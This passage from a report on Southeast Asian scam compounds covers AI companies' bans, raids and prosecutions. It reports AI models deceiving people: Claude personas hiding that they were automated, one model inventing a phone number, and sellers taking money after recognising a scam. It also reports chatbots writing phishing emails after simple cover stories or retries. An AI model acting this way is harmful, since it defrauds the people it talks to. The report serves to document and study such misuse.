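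Naming trafficking in a usage policy probably makes little practical difference. The Poipet users OpenAI banned kept records of workers' debts, but they were also defrauding people, so a ban on fraud would have covered them. The wording might matter for a recruiter who used a model only to write job adverts for a compound, but such adverts rarely reveal what the job is.

OpenAI's newest rule requires services that let other people use its models directly to get its approval. The rule exempts applications that use a model only to power a feature, so it probably wouldn't cover a program like KT Smart Translation. It might cover CloudSeven, which let customers choose a model. OpenAI once required every developer to register their application. It dropped that requirement in November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and said it would monitor for violations instead. Checking customers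 before granting API access, as C4ADS proposes, would partly reverse that decision.

### How a ban comes about

Some protections work within a single conversation. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters (2025) that filters check the user's message before it reaches the model, the model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and more filters check the reply. These protections work best when a request reveals its purpose. A worker's request to translate "Have you eaten?" gives no sign of fraud, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested never flagged a romance-baiting dialogue for the right reason.

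The companies therefore also monitor accounts over time. Neither has published how suspicious an account must look before it closes it. (Outsiders know Meta's threshold for advertisers only because documents leaked.)

Several published investigations began with leads from outside the companies. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the Urdu task scam, and WhatsApp supplied the lead in the Poipet case. The Wrong Number scammers texted an OpenAI investigator, as did people running a Cambodian investment scam later. In 2026 OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had banned three accounts for supporting online scams, based on information the reporters had shared. The companies' own monitoring may be missing a lot, or cases that start with a tip may be easier to write about. Neither company reports what share of its scam cases started with a tip.

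Investigators then look for the rest of the group behind a suspicious account. They link accounts through shared infrastructure and compare what users typed with what is publicly visible. In one case, OpenAI found that law firms its users were promoting showed no sign of being licensed and listed street addresses that did not seem to exist.

After a ban, the company uses what it learned to look for similar activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the example of a group that stole data and demanded ransoms. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, began building a classifier (a program trained to recognise that kind of activity), and sent partners technical indicators such as web domains and network addresses.

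Bans apply equally to captives and willing fraudsters, and a captive who loses access to ChatGPT may still have to meet the same quota.

### Scammers who used ChatGPT as an assistant

In most of the disclosed cases, people ran the scam and used the model for writing, translation and office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks the company banned over three months, which probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI found that they mostly used AI to support existing scams rather than to invent new ones.

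Several of the networks ran fake investment firms. They advertised online, invited people into private chat groups and steered them towards fake trading platforms. One group, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of its firm's experts and then posts in their voices. When a target replied, the scammers often pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as the expert.

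Another group sent bulk text messages to American phones, inviting people to WhatsApp groups named after a legitimate investment firm. Scammers played all of the roughly half a dozen members who discussed their investments there, some confidently and some with doubts, including one who acted as the expert. They had used the model to translate the whole script from Chinese in one block before posting it.

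A group in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise staff schedules, allocate desks and dormitory beds, and manage accounts. Some of its users asked about the penalties for online scamming. The dormitories suggest that workers lived on the site, as they do in scam compounds, but don't show whether they could leave.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group that targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. The group invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre, and asked for fees in advance. The scammers used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, but mostly to translate messages. The evidence that people encountered this scam is better than in most of these cases, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about it. According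 to the scammers' messages, some people lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### Software that talks to the target

A scam group could also connect a model to a chat program so that no person has to copy each message. Anthropic's August 2025 report covers a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure counts the scammers using the bot, some of whom may have tried it only once. They needed no account with Anthropic, so banning the bot's operator could cut all of them off from Claude at once, but the operator could restore the service by switching to another model.

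#### A partly automated dating agency

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a scam that automated first contact and relied on people for much of the rest. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men who seemed interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advert led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to Telegram.

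The operation was a task scam with a romantic theme. Human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies both handled the conversation on Telegram. A feed of AI-written announcements congratulated fictitious customers on their prizes. Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers finished with one large demand, which they called the "kill", and then blocked him.

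The handover from receptionist to mentor resembles the division of labour that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. In other cases, scammers used ChatGPT to write to targets in languages they didn't know. Here the targets and workers both spoke Indonesian, and one use of ChatGPT was to translate between the workers and Chinese-speaking supervisors who couldn't otherwise talk to them.

The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI estimates that they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. If they took in $3,000 a day and defrauded 300 people a month, the average loss would be $300. The one demand OpenAI published, for 20.5 million rupiah, was worth about $1,200 at more than 16,000 rupiah to the dollar, though OpenAI converts it to $12,000. An average of $300 is lower than that demand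 but plausible if many men paid for a few missions and then stopped.

OpenAI suspects that ad targeting helped this group more than the AI-written text did. Two groups with equally fluent messages can get very different results if one has bought better access to likely targets.

#### Dating apps with AI profiles

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation in which Claude held most of the conversations. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. The apps told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

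The apps targeted users in the United States. About three-quarters of the profiles a user saw were AI personas, and the rest were real people working for the studio. Chatting used up a quota, which the user could refill with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed Claude to keep the conversation going, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photographs or video calls. Gig workers handled the video calls and followed users back on social media. They also chatted by tapping one of three replies suggested by another company's model.

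Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages over the two weeks, or almost 170,000 a day. Matching that would take about 170 workers each sending 1,000 messages a day. The average user exchanged about 94 messages with the personas, so these were extended conversations.

This is the best public evidence so far that a model can hold conversations with strangers on this scale in a real fraud. It doesn't show that a model could replace the workers in a romance-baiting compound, who have to persuade people to hand over their savings. The app studio only had to keep people interested enough to buy more messages, and it still needed people for video calls, as scam compounds do.

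Anthropic does not report how many of the 25,000 people paid or how much they paid. It describes the human workers as paid by the message or call, not as captives, and the studio was not a compound.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Its instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the payments or the deception, so the failure is usually understandable. It is harder to excuse in the few exchanges where the model identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character anyway.

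Most of the accounts the studio used to access Claude belonged to reseller networks that rotate large numbers of accounts. Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which, like WhatsApp's, can work even when every message looks harmless.

### The companies' reports as evidence

Both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse." Treating the dating apps as typical would overstate how automated scams are. OpenAI's 2025 report, which says most scammers' requests were for simple tasks like translation, gives a better idea of the ordinary case.

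OpenAI and Anthropic publish few totals. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites OpenAI as having disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, but that number also covers hacking and political influence campaigns. Neither company reports how many accounts it bans for scams each quarter, how long it usually takes to ban an account after its first scam message, or how many bans it reverses on appeal. Meta does publish removal totals, though they are hard to interpret.

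The evidence on financial losses is even weaker. OpenAI relies mainly on what the scammers typed and cautions that it cannot verify their claims. Police and banks could check these claims, but the published reports are rarely linked to a court case or a list of payments.

The companies also want to appear vigilant, which could lead them to publish their successes and leave out groups that operated for a year before anyone noticed. However, the reports do include some embarrassing details. Anthropic published the dating-app case even though its model had almost never broken character. It also admitted in its 2026 report that Claude refused a request in a state surveillance case, then complied when the user tried again.

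The reports are therefore good evidence that scammers use these models for particular tasks, but poor evidence of how common each use is. A yearly count of published cases would mostly reflect the companies' choices.

#### How often people use ChatGPT to spot scams

OpenAI's October 2025 report estimates that people use ChatGPT millions of times a month to identify scams, up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone and suggest sensible precautions.

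The estimate implies a lot of misuse. If "millions" means at least two million checks a month, and the checks outnumber scam uses by no more than three to one, then scammers used ChatGPT more than 600,000 times a month. (This assumes that OpenAI counted both in the same way, which it doesn't explain.)

The true ratio of scam checks to scam uses is probably lower than three to one, because scam checks are much easier to recognise. Someone who pastes in a text message and asks whether it is a scam makes the purpose clear, but a scammer can ask for a Swahili translation without revealing what it is for. OpenAI can count only the scam uses it detects, so its ratio rises when scammers hide their activity better.

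Using ChatGPT to check a message and using it to run a scam also differ in importance. One translated advert may reach thousands of people, while a check usually protects one person, who was already suspicious enough to ask. But that person might otherwise have lost their savings. The checks provide a benefit that bans and refusals can't, but we can't use the ratio of checks to scam uses to determine whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A survey of people who had checked a message, covering what they did next and whether they would otherwise have paid, would be more informative.

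### Whether banned users come back

OpenAI says that banned scammers, especially large scam centres, very often start again with some changes. When WhatsApp closed the investment groups run by the Cambodian scammers who had texted OpenAI's investigator, the scammers told targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Scammers in Cambodia also asked ChatGPT to remove punctuation that people associate with AI writing.

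Anthropic forbids banned users from opening new accounts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how often banned users return. The most detailed example doesn't involve scams. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. In another case unrelated to scams, an operation that had lost nearly 5,000 accounts quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

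A vendor of scam software such as CloudSeven could do the same, probably at little cost. All the scam-related misuse Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest ones.

Sharing information with other companies can make a ban last longer. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave information to the providers of the other models and to Apple and Google, whose app stores the studio needed. Removal from the stores would probably hurt the studio more than losing Claude, because the studio would have to attract users again. Anthropic does not say whether Apple or Google removed the apps.

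OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they have robust programmes for stopping scammers from abusing their tools. But Sascha Meinrath, a professor at Penn State University, said that technology companies in general, including internet providers, lack a reason to spend more on this, because in the US "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". AI providers do have some reason to act, since scams damage their reputations and resellers who use stolen payment cards cost them money. Still, the three bans linked to AP's reporting suggest that journalists could find users whom OpenAI had missed.

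### Whether the models refuse

Bans matter more because models do not reliably refuse to help with fraud. In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused openly fraudulent requests, but all six wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple cover story.

Refusals were also inconsistent. Grok rejected one request as unethical, then fulfilled the same request a few minutes later in a new chat. Inconsistent refusals provide little protection because users can easily try again. If a model refuses a request 70 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of success.

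Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters on the test, ran a more systematic comparison with Lermen. They gave six models 40 requests each, ten in each of four styles, and had another model judge whether the replies amounted to phishing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Each of the other four complied with at least 70 percent of the requests in at least one style.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Reuters that companies with the least restrictive policies have an advantage in attracting users. Willner likewise said that, to stay competitive, companies weigh blocking too little against blocking too much. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters showed it the results. Anthropic said that phishing breaks its rules and that it may suspend accounts for it. OpenAI described its several layers of safety but declined to comment on the results.

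#### How many older people clicked

To test whether the emails worked, Heiding and Reuters recruited 108 older people from a large seniors' community and a computer club in California who agreed to take part in a study about emails. Reporters picked the nine messages that seemed most likely to deceive, written by five of the chatbots, and each person received one to three of them. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the study.

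Twelve people clicked, about 11 percent. For comparison, Reuters mentions that 5.8 percent of the test scam emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their own staff fooled the recipient. That figure is a share of emails, so the comparable rate for Heiding and Lermen, who sent 268 emails, is 4.5 percent. With only 12 clicks, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, so the two results are compatible.

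The test doesn't show that AI made the emails more persuasive, because nobody in it received an email written by a person. An earlier study led by Heiding found that phishing emails from ChatGPT could work as well on university students as human-written ones. Choosing the nine best emails probably raised the click rate, though telling people they were in a study about emails and then sending several within days probably lowered it. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 as "compromised", but clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

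The results are weak evidence about which chatbot is the most dangerous. Meta AI's emails drew eight of the clicks and ChatGPT's drew none, but only 33 of the emails came from ChatGPT. Even if those 33 were as persuasive as the average email, there would be a 22 percent chance of no clicks. Reuters warns that the study wasn't designed to compare the chatbots.

#### Newer models

Squire's delivery-fee experiment, from November 2026, tested more recent models. Each model played both the seller, who offered free garden furniture, and the buyer, who had one of four levels of caution. Squire used no tricks to bypass the models' safeguards. The results for six of the ten models, out of 120 conversations each, were as follows.

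| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Was paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |

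Opus rarely refused, but it protected most buyers by letting them pay on delivery. Counting only refusals and warnings would make Opus look worse than Kimi, although Kimi took the money about four times as often. Sonnet took the money three times as often as Opus, so a company's newer models don't necessarily behave alike.

The test is partly unfair, because the instructions never used the word "scam" or said that the furniture would not arrive. A model could reasonably assume that the offer of delivery was honest. But some behaviour was deceptive whatever the model assumed. Kimi gave the most suspicious buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. Across the ten models, the seller's messages or reasoning identified the exchange as a possible scam in 472 conversations, and the seller still took the money in 133 of them.

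Grok was willing to write phishing emails in 2025 but refused 120 times in 2026, which may reflect better training or only a different test. Repeating the 2025 requests with current models would settle this. Even if models refused every openly fraudulent request, the effect on scam compounds would be limited, because so much of what their workers ask for is translation and small talk.

Neither test measured whether the provider would have noticed the account and closed it. That would be more useful to know, but outsiders can't easily find out, because OpenAI's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic requires permission before anyone deliberately gets Claude to produce harmful output. The companies could invite researchers to run a few dozen simulated scams on informed volunteers, without telling the enforcement team which accounts were involved. This would show what share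 of the accounts the team caught, and how many days each had operated and how many messages it had sent before it was caught.

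## Police raids, prosecutions and seizures since 2025

When OpenAI or Anthropic closes an account, the worker who used it stays in the compound. Soldiers and police can get workers out, and since early 2025 they have raided hundreds of sites in Myanmar and Cambodia. Governments have also charged alleged owners, seized their money and cut compounds off from the internet. Many of these actions achieved their immediate aims, such as closing a site, jailing a suspect or disabling an account, but signs that the industry shrank are much harder to find.

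### Myanmar

In February 2025, raids carried out under pressure from China brought more than 7,000 workers out of scam compounds around Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border. That was about 6 percent of the 120,000 people OHCHR had estimated were in Myanmar's scam hubs in 2023. *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams*, by the AP journalist Kinetz (2025), reports that the scams continued. In December, C4ADS examined satellite images of 21 compounds in the township and found that 14 had built or expanded since January. Some had added solar panels, which would reduce the effect of the power cuts Thailand had imposed on them.

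KK Park, where Duncan Okindo had been held, was one of the 14. Myanmar's military raided it in October 2025 and spent weeks blowing up and bulldozing buildings. By December 13 the government said it had demolished 413 buildings and would clear the other 222. The Center for Information Resilience, a London non-profit, studied images of the first wave of demolition and found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. The two counts cover different dates, but most of the buildings still looked wholly or partly intact in images from December 4.

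The streets were empty, though, and Eric Heintz of International Justice Mission thought nobody could restart operations there at the same scale. Most of the workers had gone elsewhere. About 1,500, out of a workforce estimated in the tens of thousands, reached Thailand through official channels. One worker told Kinetz that her company had moved computers, Wi-Fi gear and dozens of people to Huanya, a nearby compound, to restart a gold investment scam. More than 200 African workers went to another compound, Apollo.

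According to US and European sanctions notices, a militia allied with the military protected KK Park. Jason Tower of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime thought the raid was meant to relieve American and Chinese pressure while the business continued.

On November 21, 2025, the Karen National Union, a rebel group fighting Myanmar's military, captured a compound called Shunda Park. It gave Thai investigators 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards. Myanmar state television, meanwhile, showed a steamroller crushing scammers' computers, though a state newspaper insisted that officials had collected all the evidence properly. The rebels had their own reasons to look better than the military, but investigators can use the phones to identify bosses and targets, and the phones may hold debt records like those in the Poipet case.

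By the following June, at least 25 new compounds had appeared deep inside Myanmar, according to *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an AP investigation published by ABC News. The finding is based on satellite images that International Justice Mission analysed and AP reviewed. This is the best evidence that the border crackdown moved the business, but it doesn't show how many people work at the new sites. KK Park alone had more than 600 buildings, so 25 smaller sites could hold fewer workers than the border compounds lost.

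Scam compounds were still operating on Myanmar's border with Thailand in late 2026. On November 27, 13 months after the raid on KK Park, troops raided three compounds in a single ward of Myawaddy and detained more than 150 people, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026). On November 25, DVB's *Myanmar authorities scrutinize foreigners in Yangon as scam syndicates shift* (2026) described syndicates moving into the country's major cities.

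### Cambodia

Between July 2025 and October 2026, Cambodian authorities took action against 972 scam locations, sent 23,760 foreigners home and put 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). They also revoked 18 casino licences and froze more than $300 million in bank accounts.

The pace of raids seems to have increased. In late August the government had claimed just over 700 compounds and 3,400 suspects, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, police went from about 50 sites a month to well over 100. But the number of sites can also rise because operators have split up. If raids on one big compound push its tenants into ten villas, police can then raid ten more sites and find the same people.

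The averages fit that explanation. The people sent home and those in detention together come to about 30 per site, far fewer than in a compound large enough to have its own supermarket. Some larger sites may also have emptied before police arrived. The total doesn't show how much of the industry Cambodia has closed, because nobody has published how many sites are still open.

### Charging the owners and taking the money

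Raids mostly catch the workers who carry out the scams. In late 2025 and early 2026, governments in the region also began to pursue the financiers and executives allegedly behind the scams, as the Thai news site Prachatai describes in *ทุบตึกเคเคปาร์ค-ชเวก๊กโก่ แต่สแกมเมอร์ไม่ได้หายไปไหน!* (2026).

In the biggest case, US prosecutors on October 14, 2025 charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian property, banking and casino conglomerate, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he ran at least ten forced-labour compounds in Cambodia, and that two of them held 1,250 phones controlling about 76,000 social media accounts. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group's alleged network the same day. Prince Group had earlier denied laundering money, and Cambodia's interior ministry initially said that the company complied with the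 law.

US authorities also seized 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, the largest seizure in the Justice Department's history. The tracing firm Elliptic linked the coins to a mining company called LuBian, which lost almost the same number in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. If that link is right, most of the $15 billion comes from the rise in bitcoin's price, and the coins went unmoved for more than three years. The loss would have been large for their owner, but compounds that had paid for guards and food without that money could presumably keep doing so.

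Smaller seizures may do more to disrupt a compound's daily business if they intercept incoming payments. A 2026 police operation across 97 countries intercepted $293 million, about 2 percent of the value of the bitcoin, and made more than 5,800 arrests, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). The operation covered many kinds of scams, so most of those arrested may have had no connection to compounds.

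The sanctions had at least one quick effect. The night after the announcement, several companies in a compound in Sihanoukville, on Cambodia's coast, dissolved and their foreign staff left in large numbers. Because there was no police raid, no one interviewed the workers or collected their phones.

Cambodia arrested Chen on January 6, 2026, and sent him to China, which had been investigating his group since about 2020. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he will probably never stand trial there. Cambodia sent two more alleged members of the group to China in April and June. Taiwan indicted 62 people linked to the group in March, and a Hong Kong court froze about HK$8.9 billion of its assets in May.

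China has punished compound bosses more severely than any other country. In September 2025 a court in Wenzhou sentenced to death 11 people linked to the Ming family, which had run scam compounds in Kokang, in northern Myanmar. China executed them the following January. This might deter other bosses, but it might also encourage them to defraud Americans or Germans instead of Chinese people. Executions also remove witnesses who could have testified about the officials and militias that protected them.

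American totals are the hardest to interpret. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a crackdown covering more than 800 defendants, but these included prisoners in Georgia who allegedly phoned strangers about missed jury duty, and a broker in Mexico who sold lists of older Americans. The FBI separately said that under Operation Blackout it had seized nearly $17 billion, dismantled more than 29 compounds and helped bring home over 2,200 trafficked workers (Markovic, 2026, *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings*). The $17 billion probably includes the Prince bitcoin, which would leave roughly $2 billion from everything else.

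### Cutting off accounts and internet connections

The United States set up the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to unite prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service against scam compounds. From May 18 to 21, 2026, it met in Washington with companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Coinbase and SpaceX, and with police from five other countries. Investigators gave the companies leads, and the companies closed accounts, servers and connections that broke their rules. The closures included more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, according to the Justice Department's statement in the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026).

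Nearly all the accounts removed in the four-day operation seem to have been Meta's. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) lists 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram, plus 20,000 accounts at Microsoft. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam-centre accounts in 2025, so the operation equalled about seven weeks of removals at that rate. The companies also froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency, which is how much Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud about every five hours in 2025.

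Similar operations before and after it removed ever more accounts, but the number of arrests didn't grow with them.

| Joint operation in 2026 | Accounts disabled | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| March, South-East Asia | 150,000 | 21 |
| May, South-East Asia | 1.4 million | 7 (Justice Department) or 63 (Meta) |
| October, West Africa | 3.7 million | 28 |

The March figures come from Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026), and the October figures come from Starks' *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (2026). The October operation also rescued 117 trafficking victims, and Nation Thailand's *FBI and Meta Join Forces with Thai Police* (2026) reports 300 people rescued in March. These numbers are small compared with the millions of accounts, but compounds can replace a Facebook profile more easily than a rescued person.

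The Strike Force has also targeted the industry's suppliers. In September 2026 it acted against Xinbi, the marketplace that had recovered from Telegram's bans, and restrained $52 million in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

#### Starlink

Compounds in remote parts of Myanmar need an internet connection that the Thai or Myanmar authorities can't easily cut. Many have used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 units in Myanmar around the time of the KK Park raid, but Kinetz found two compounds still online through Starlink afterwards. A worker at one said three of his company's units had stopped working but a fourth still worked. AP gave SpaceX both locations and received no reply. Of the 25 new compounds, at least 13 connected through Starlink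 between early March and the end of May 2026.

Later restrictions apparently had more effect. By August, compounds that had moved to the mountains south of Myawaddy were giving up on Starlink because the connection had become too slow, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. The compounds had been paying up to 300,000 baht for a unit that normally costs about 30,000. They replaced Starlink with fibre-optic cable laid from Myawaddy through a war zone. This account relies on unnamed residents.

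People living through the war had no such alternative. The free-expression group Athan estimates that SpaceX has cut off more than a fifth of the Starlink devices in Myanmar since June 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). On November 7 an air strike on a village in Sagaing killed 11 people, four of them children. A resident said that local forces had known the school was a target and had sent a warning online, but the village had lost its Starlink connection. Most of the blame lies with the military, which dropped the bombs and had cut ordinary phone and internet lines across much of the country. Still, SpaceX could do less harm by disabling only the units at known compounds, which AP and International Justice Mission have shown outsiders can identify, instead of cutting off unregistered devices everywhere.

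### Whether the industry shrank

Reported US losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose from $3.96 billion in 2023 to $5.8 billion in 2024 and more than $7.2 billion in 2025. Growth slowed from 46 percent to 24 percent, but the crackdown can't explain much of the slowdown because the KK Park raid, the Prince charges and the Strike Force all came in the last quarter of 2025. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so figures for the first full year of enforcement will probably appear in the spring of 2027.

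A fall in reported American losses might not mean that fraud had declined overall. Compounds that lose access to American targets may turn to other countries, where losses would be recorded by other agencies or not at all. Adding up reports from the United States, Europe and Asia for the same months would be a fairer test.

The FBI also estimates that it prevented more than $690 million in losses, or about $63,000 per person, by warning 11,000 Americans that scammers were targeting them. The warnings are probably worthwhile, since they reach people while scammers are still building trust, before most of the money has been sent. But it is difficult to know how much those people would otherwise have lost. Comparing people warned this month with similar people warned a month later would give a better estimate.

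Nobody has good enough figures on the number of captives to detect a fall. The 23,760 foreigners sent home from Cambodia equal almost a quarter of the 100,000 workers OHCHR estimated were there in 2023. That would be a large reduction if none had been replaced or come back. But the rise in trafficking that the UN's migration agency reported came a year into Cambodia's crackdown, though rescues may have added to the number of known cases.

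Recruitment continued after the KK Park raid, and many offers to displaced workers appeared on Telegram. One company promised direct flights from Yangon to Phnom Penh for applicants with passports and a car for those without. Cambodia's own crackdown was five months old by then, but the advertiser evidently still considered Phnom Penh a viable place to operate.

### What AI adds to displacement

INTERPOL officials argued in early 2026 that cheap AI tools make it easier for scam groups to move and start again. This is plausible. A raided group loses its building, its equipment, some of its staff, and conversations with targets that took weeks to develop. Translation software and role-play bots could help it put new workers to work on their first day. If a program like SCRM Champion stores the chats on a vendor's servers, someone in another country could continue them, though ordinary online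 software can do that without AI.

AI doesn't supply a compound's other needs, such as walls, guards, an internet connection, phone numbers and someone to launder the money. Making it cheaper to restart after a raid also matters only if restarting was expensive without AI. For example, if a hypothetical compound brings in $1 million a month and each raid costs it $2 million in lost time and new equipment, halving that cost would save it $1 million per raid.

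| Share of two years' takings lost to raids | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One raid in two years | 8% | 4% |
| A raid every four months | 50% | 25% |

Where raids are rare, AI hardly affects whether the group restarts, because it would have restarted anyway. AI would matter much more where police raided repeatedly.

Journalists and researchers have documented well how scam operations relocate after crackdowns, but not what part AI plays. After the raid on KK Park, workers described a boss moving people and computers to another compound. If software had made experienced workers easy to replace, he would have had less reason to take dozens of them with him, and other companies would not have advertised so eagerly for those left behind. The Poipet network probably used ChatGPT during Cambodia's crackdown, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the model helped it relocate.

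One of the Telegram adverts may point to a different effect, a shift to remote work. The company wanted staff to target Americans and appeared to let them work remotely from Myawaddy, with "no daily attendance or registration required". Phones and online tools make that possible, and AI makes a lone worker more useful. Raids can't do much about fraudsters scattered across rented rooms. But someone who can work from home is less likely to be a captive, so this shift could reduce trafficking while leaving the targets of fraud no better off.

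Model providers may be able to check INTERPOL's argument. If accounts around Myawaddy went inactive on October 20, 2025, and the same personas or scripts reappeared elsewhere, OpenAI could measure the gap and see what the users first asked for when they returned. Tracing firms could compare gaps in payments for groups that had bought AI tools and groups of similar size that had not. A shorter gap among the groups with AI tools would be the first real evidence that AI speeds up recovery from a raid.

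### What happened to the workers

Some people at KK Park had a limited choice about where to go after the raid. A Filipino worker told Kinetz that he and 20 others jumped the fence, government-allied forces picked them up, and they reached Thailand. He said five Ethiopians on his team stayed because they wanted to go to another company, but he didn't explain why. A worker with no passport, no wages and a family in debt may see little point in going home. An employee at Hengsheng Park 4, where about 100 people from KK Park arrived after the raid, said, however, that his bosses wouldn't let him leave even if he paid a ransom.

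Authorities often detain people who get out of scam compounds. AP photographs from late February 2025 show people from China, Vietnam and Ethiopia sitting masked in detention near Myawaddy after their release from the compounds. In October 2025, South Koreans freed from Cambodian scam centres arrived home under arrest. When troops raided Myawaddy again in November 2026, 41 workers fled across the river, and Thai border forces arrested them.

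Under the non-punishment principle, a state should not penalise trafficked people for offences they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. This goes further than the defence of duress, which usually requires a threat at the time of the offence. Someone who typed scam messages with no guard in the room might fail that test but would still qualify for protection if he was there because traffickers held him. The principle also covers immigration offences, such as overstaying a visa after a boss has taken the worker's passport.

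UN member states agreed in June 2026 that victims of forced criminality should not be held liable, but the binding rules are weaker in Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand, which have carried out raids. Under the regional trafficking convention they have joined, governments need only consider not holding victims liable, in appropriate cases and subject to their own laws.

A state can't apply the principle to people it hasn't identified as victims. Cambodia has published how many foreigners it sent home and how many are awaiting trial, but not how many it recognised as trafficking victims. Xinhua uses both "deported" and "repatriated" for the same 23,760 people, although a deported offender and a rescued captive have different claims to help. Some of the 5,032 people in detention are probably bosses and willing fraudsters, and others may be captives. In Laos, authorities recognised hardly any of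 the people removed from one zone as victims, which is a reason to doubt that Cambodian officials have separated the two groups reliably.

Cambodia sent home about 49 foreigners a day on average, so a dozen teams could screen everyone if each interview, with an interpreter, took two hours. Raids bring in many people at once, so some would have to wait, and investigators would need decent housing for them. They would also need the phones and computers from the site, because a ledger of fines or a message refusing to let someone leave could settle questions that an interview can't.

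The hardest cases involve captives who recruited others. The Bangladeshi engineer's captors told him he could leave if he found two replacements. Someone who accepted such an offer did so because traffickers held him, a situation the non-punishment principle is meant to cover, but he also delivered two people into the same captivity. A prosecutor could reasonably treat him as a victim for the scam messages and still investigate the recruitment, including what he knew, what threats he faced, and whether he kept recruiting after he was free.

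## Laws that make companies responsible for scams

Besides prosecuting scammers, several governments have placed legal duties on the companies scammers depend on, including social media platforms, messaging apps, phone networks and banks. These laws try to make it costly for a company to carry a scam advert or let a scam payment through.

### Singapore's rules for platforms

Singapore has some of the most detailed rules. Its Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets officials order an online service to block or remove criminal content. More than nine in ten removals have involved scams (Chua, 2026, *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*). A police office can also require high-risk services to prevent scams, through a code of practice for a group of services or a directive to one company.

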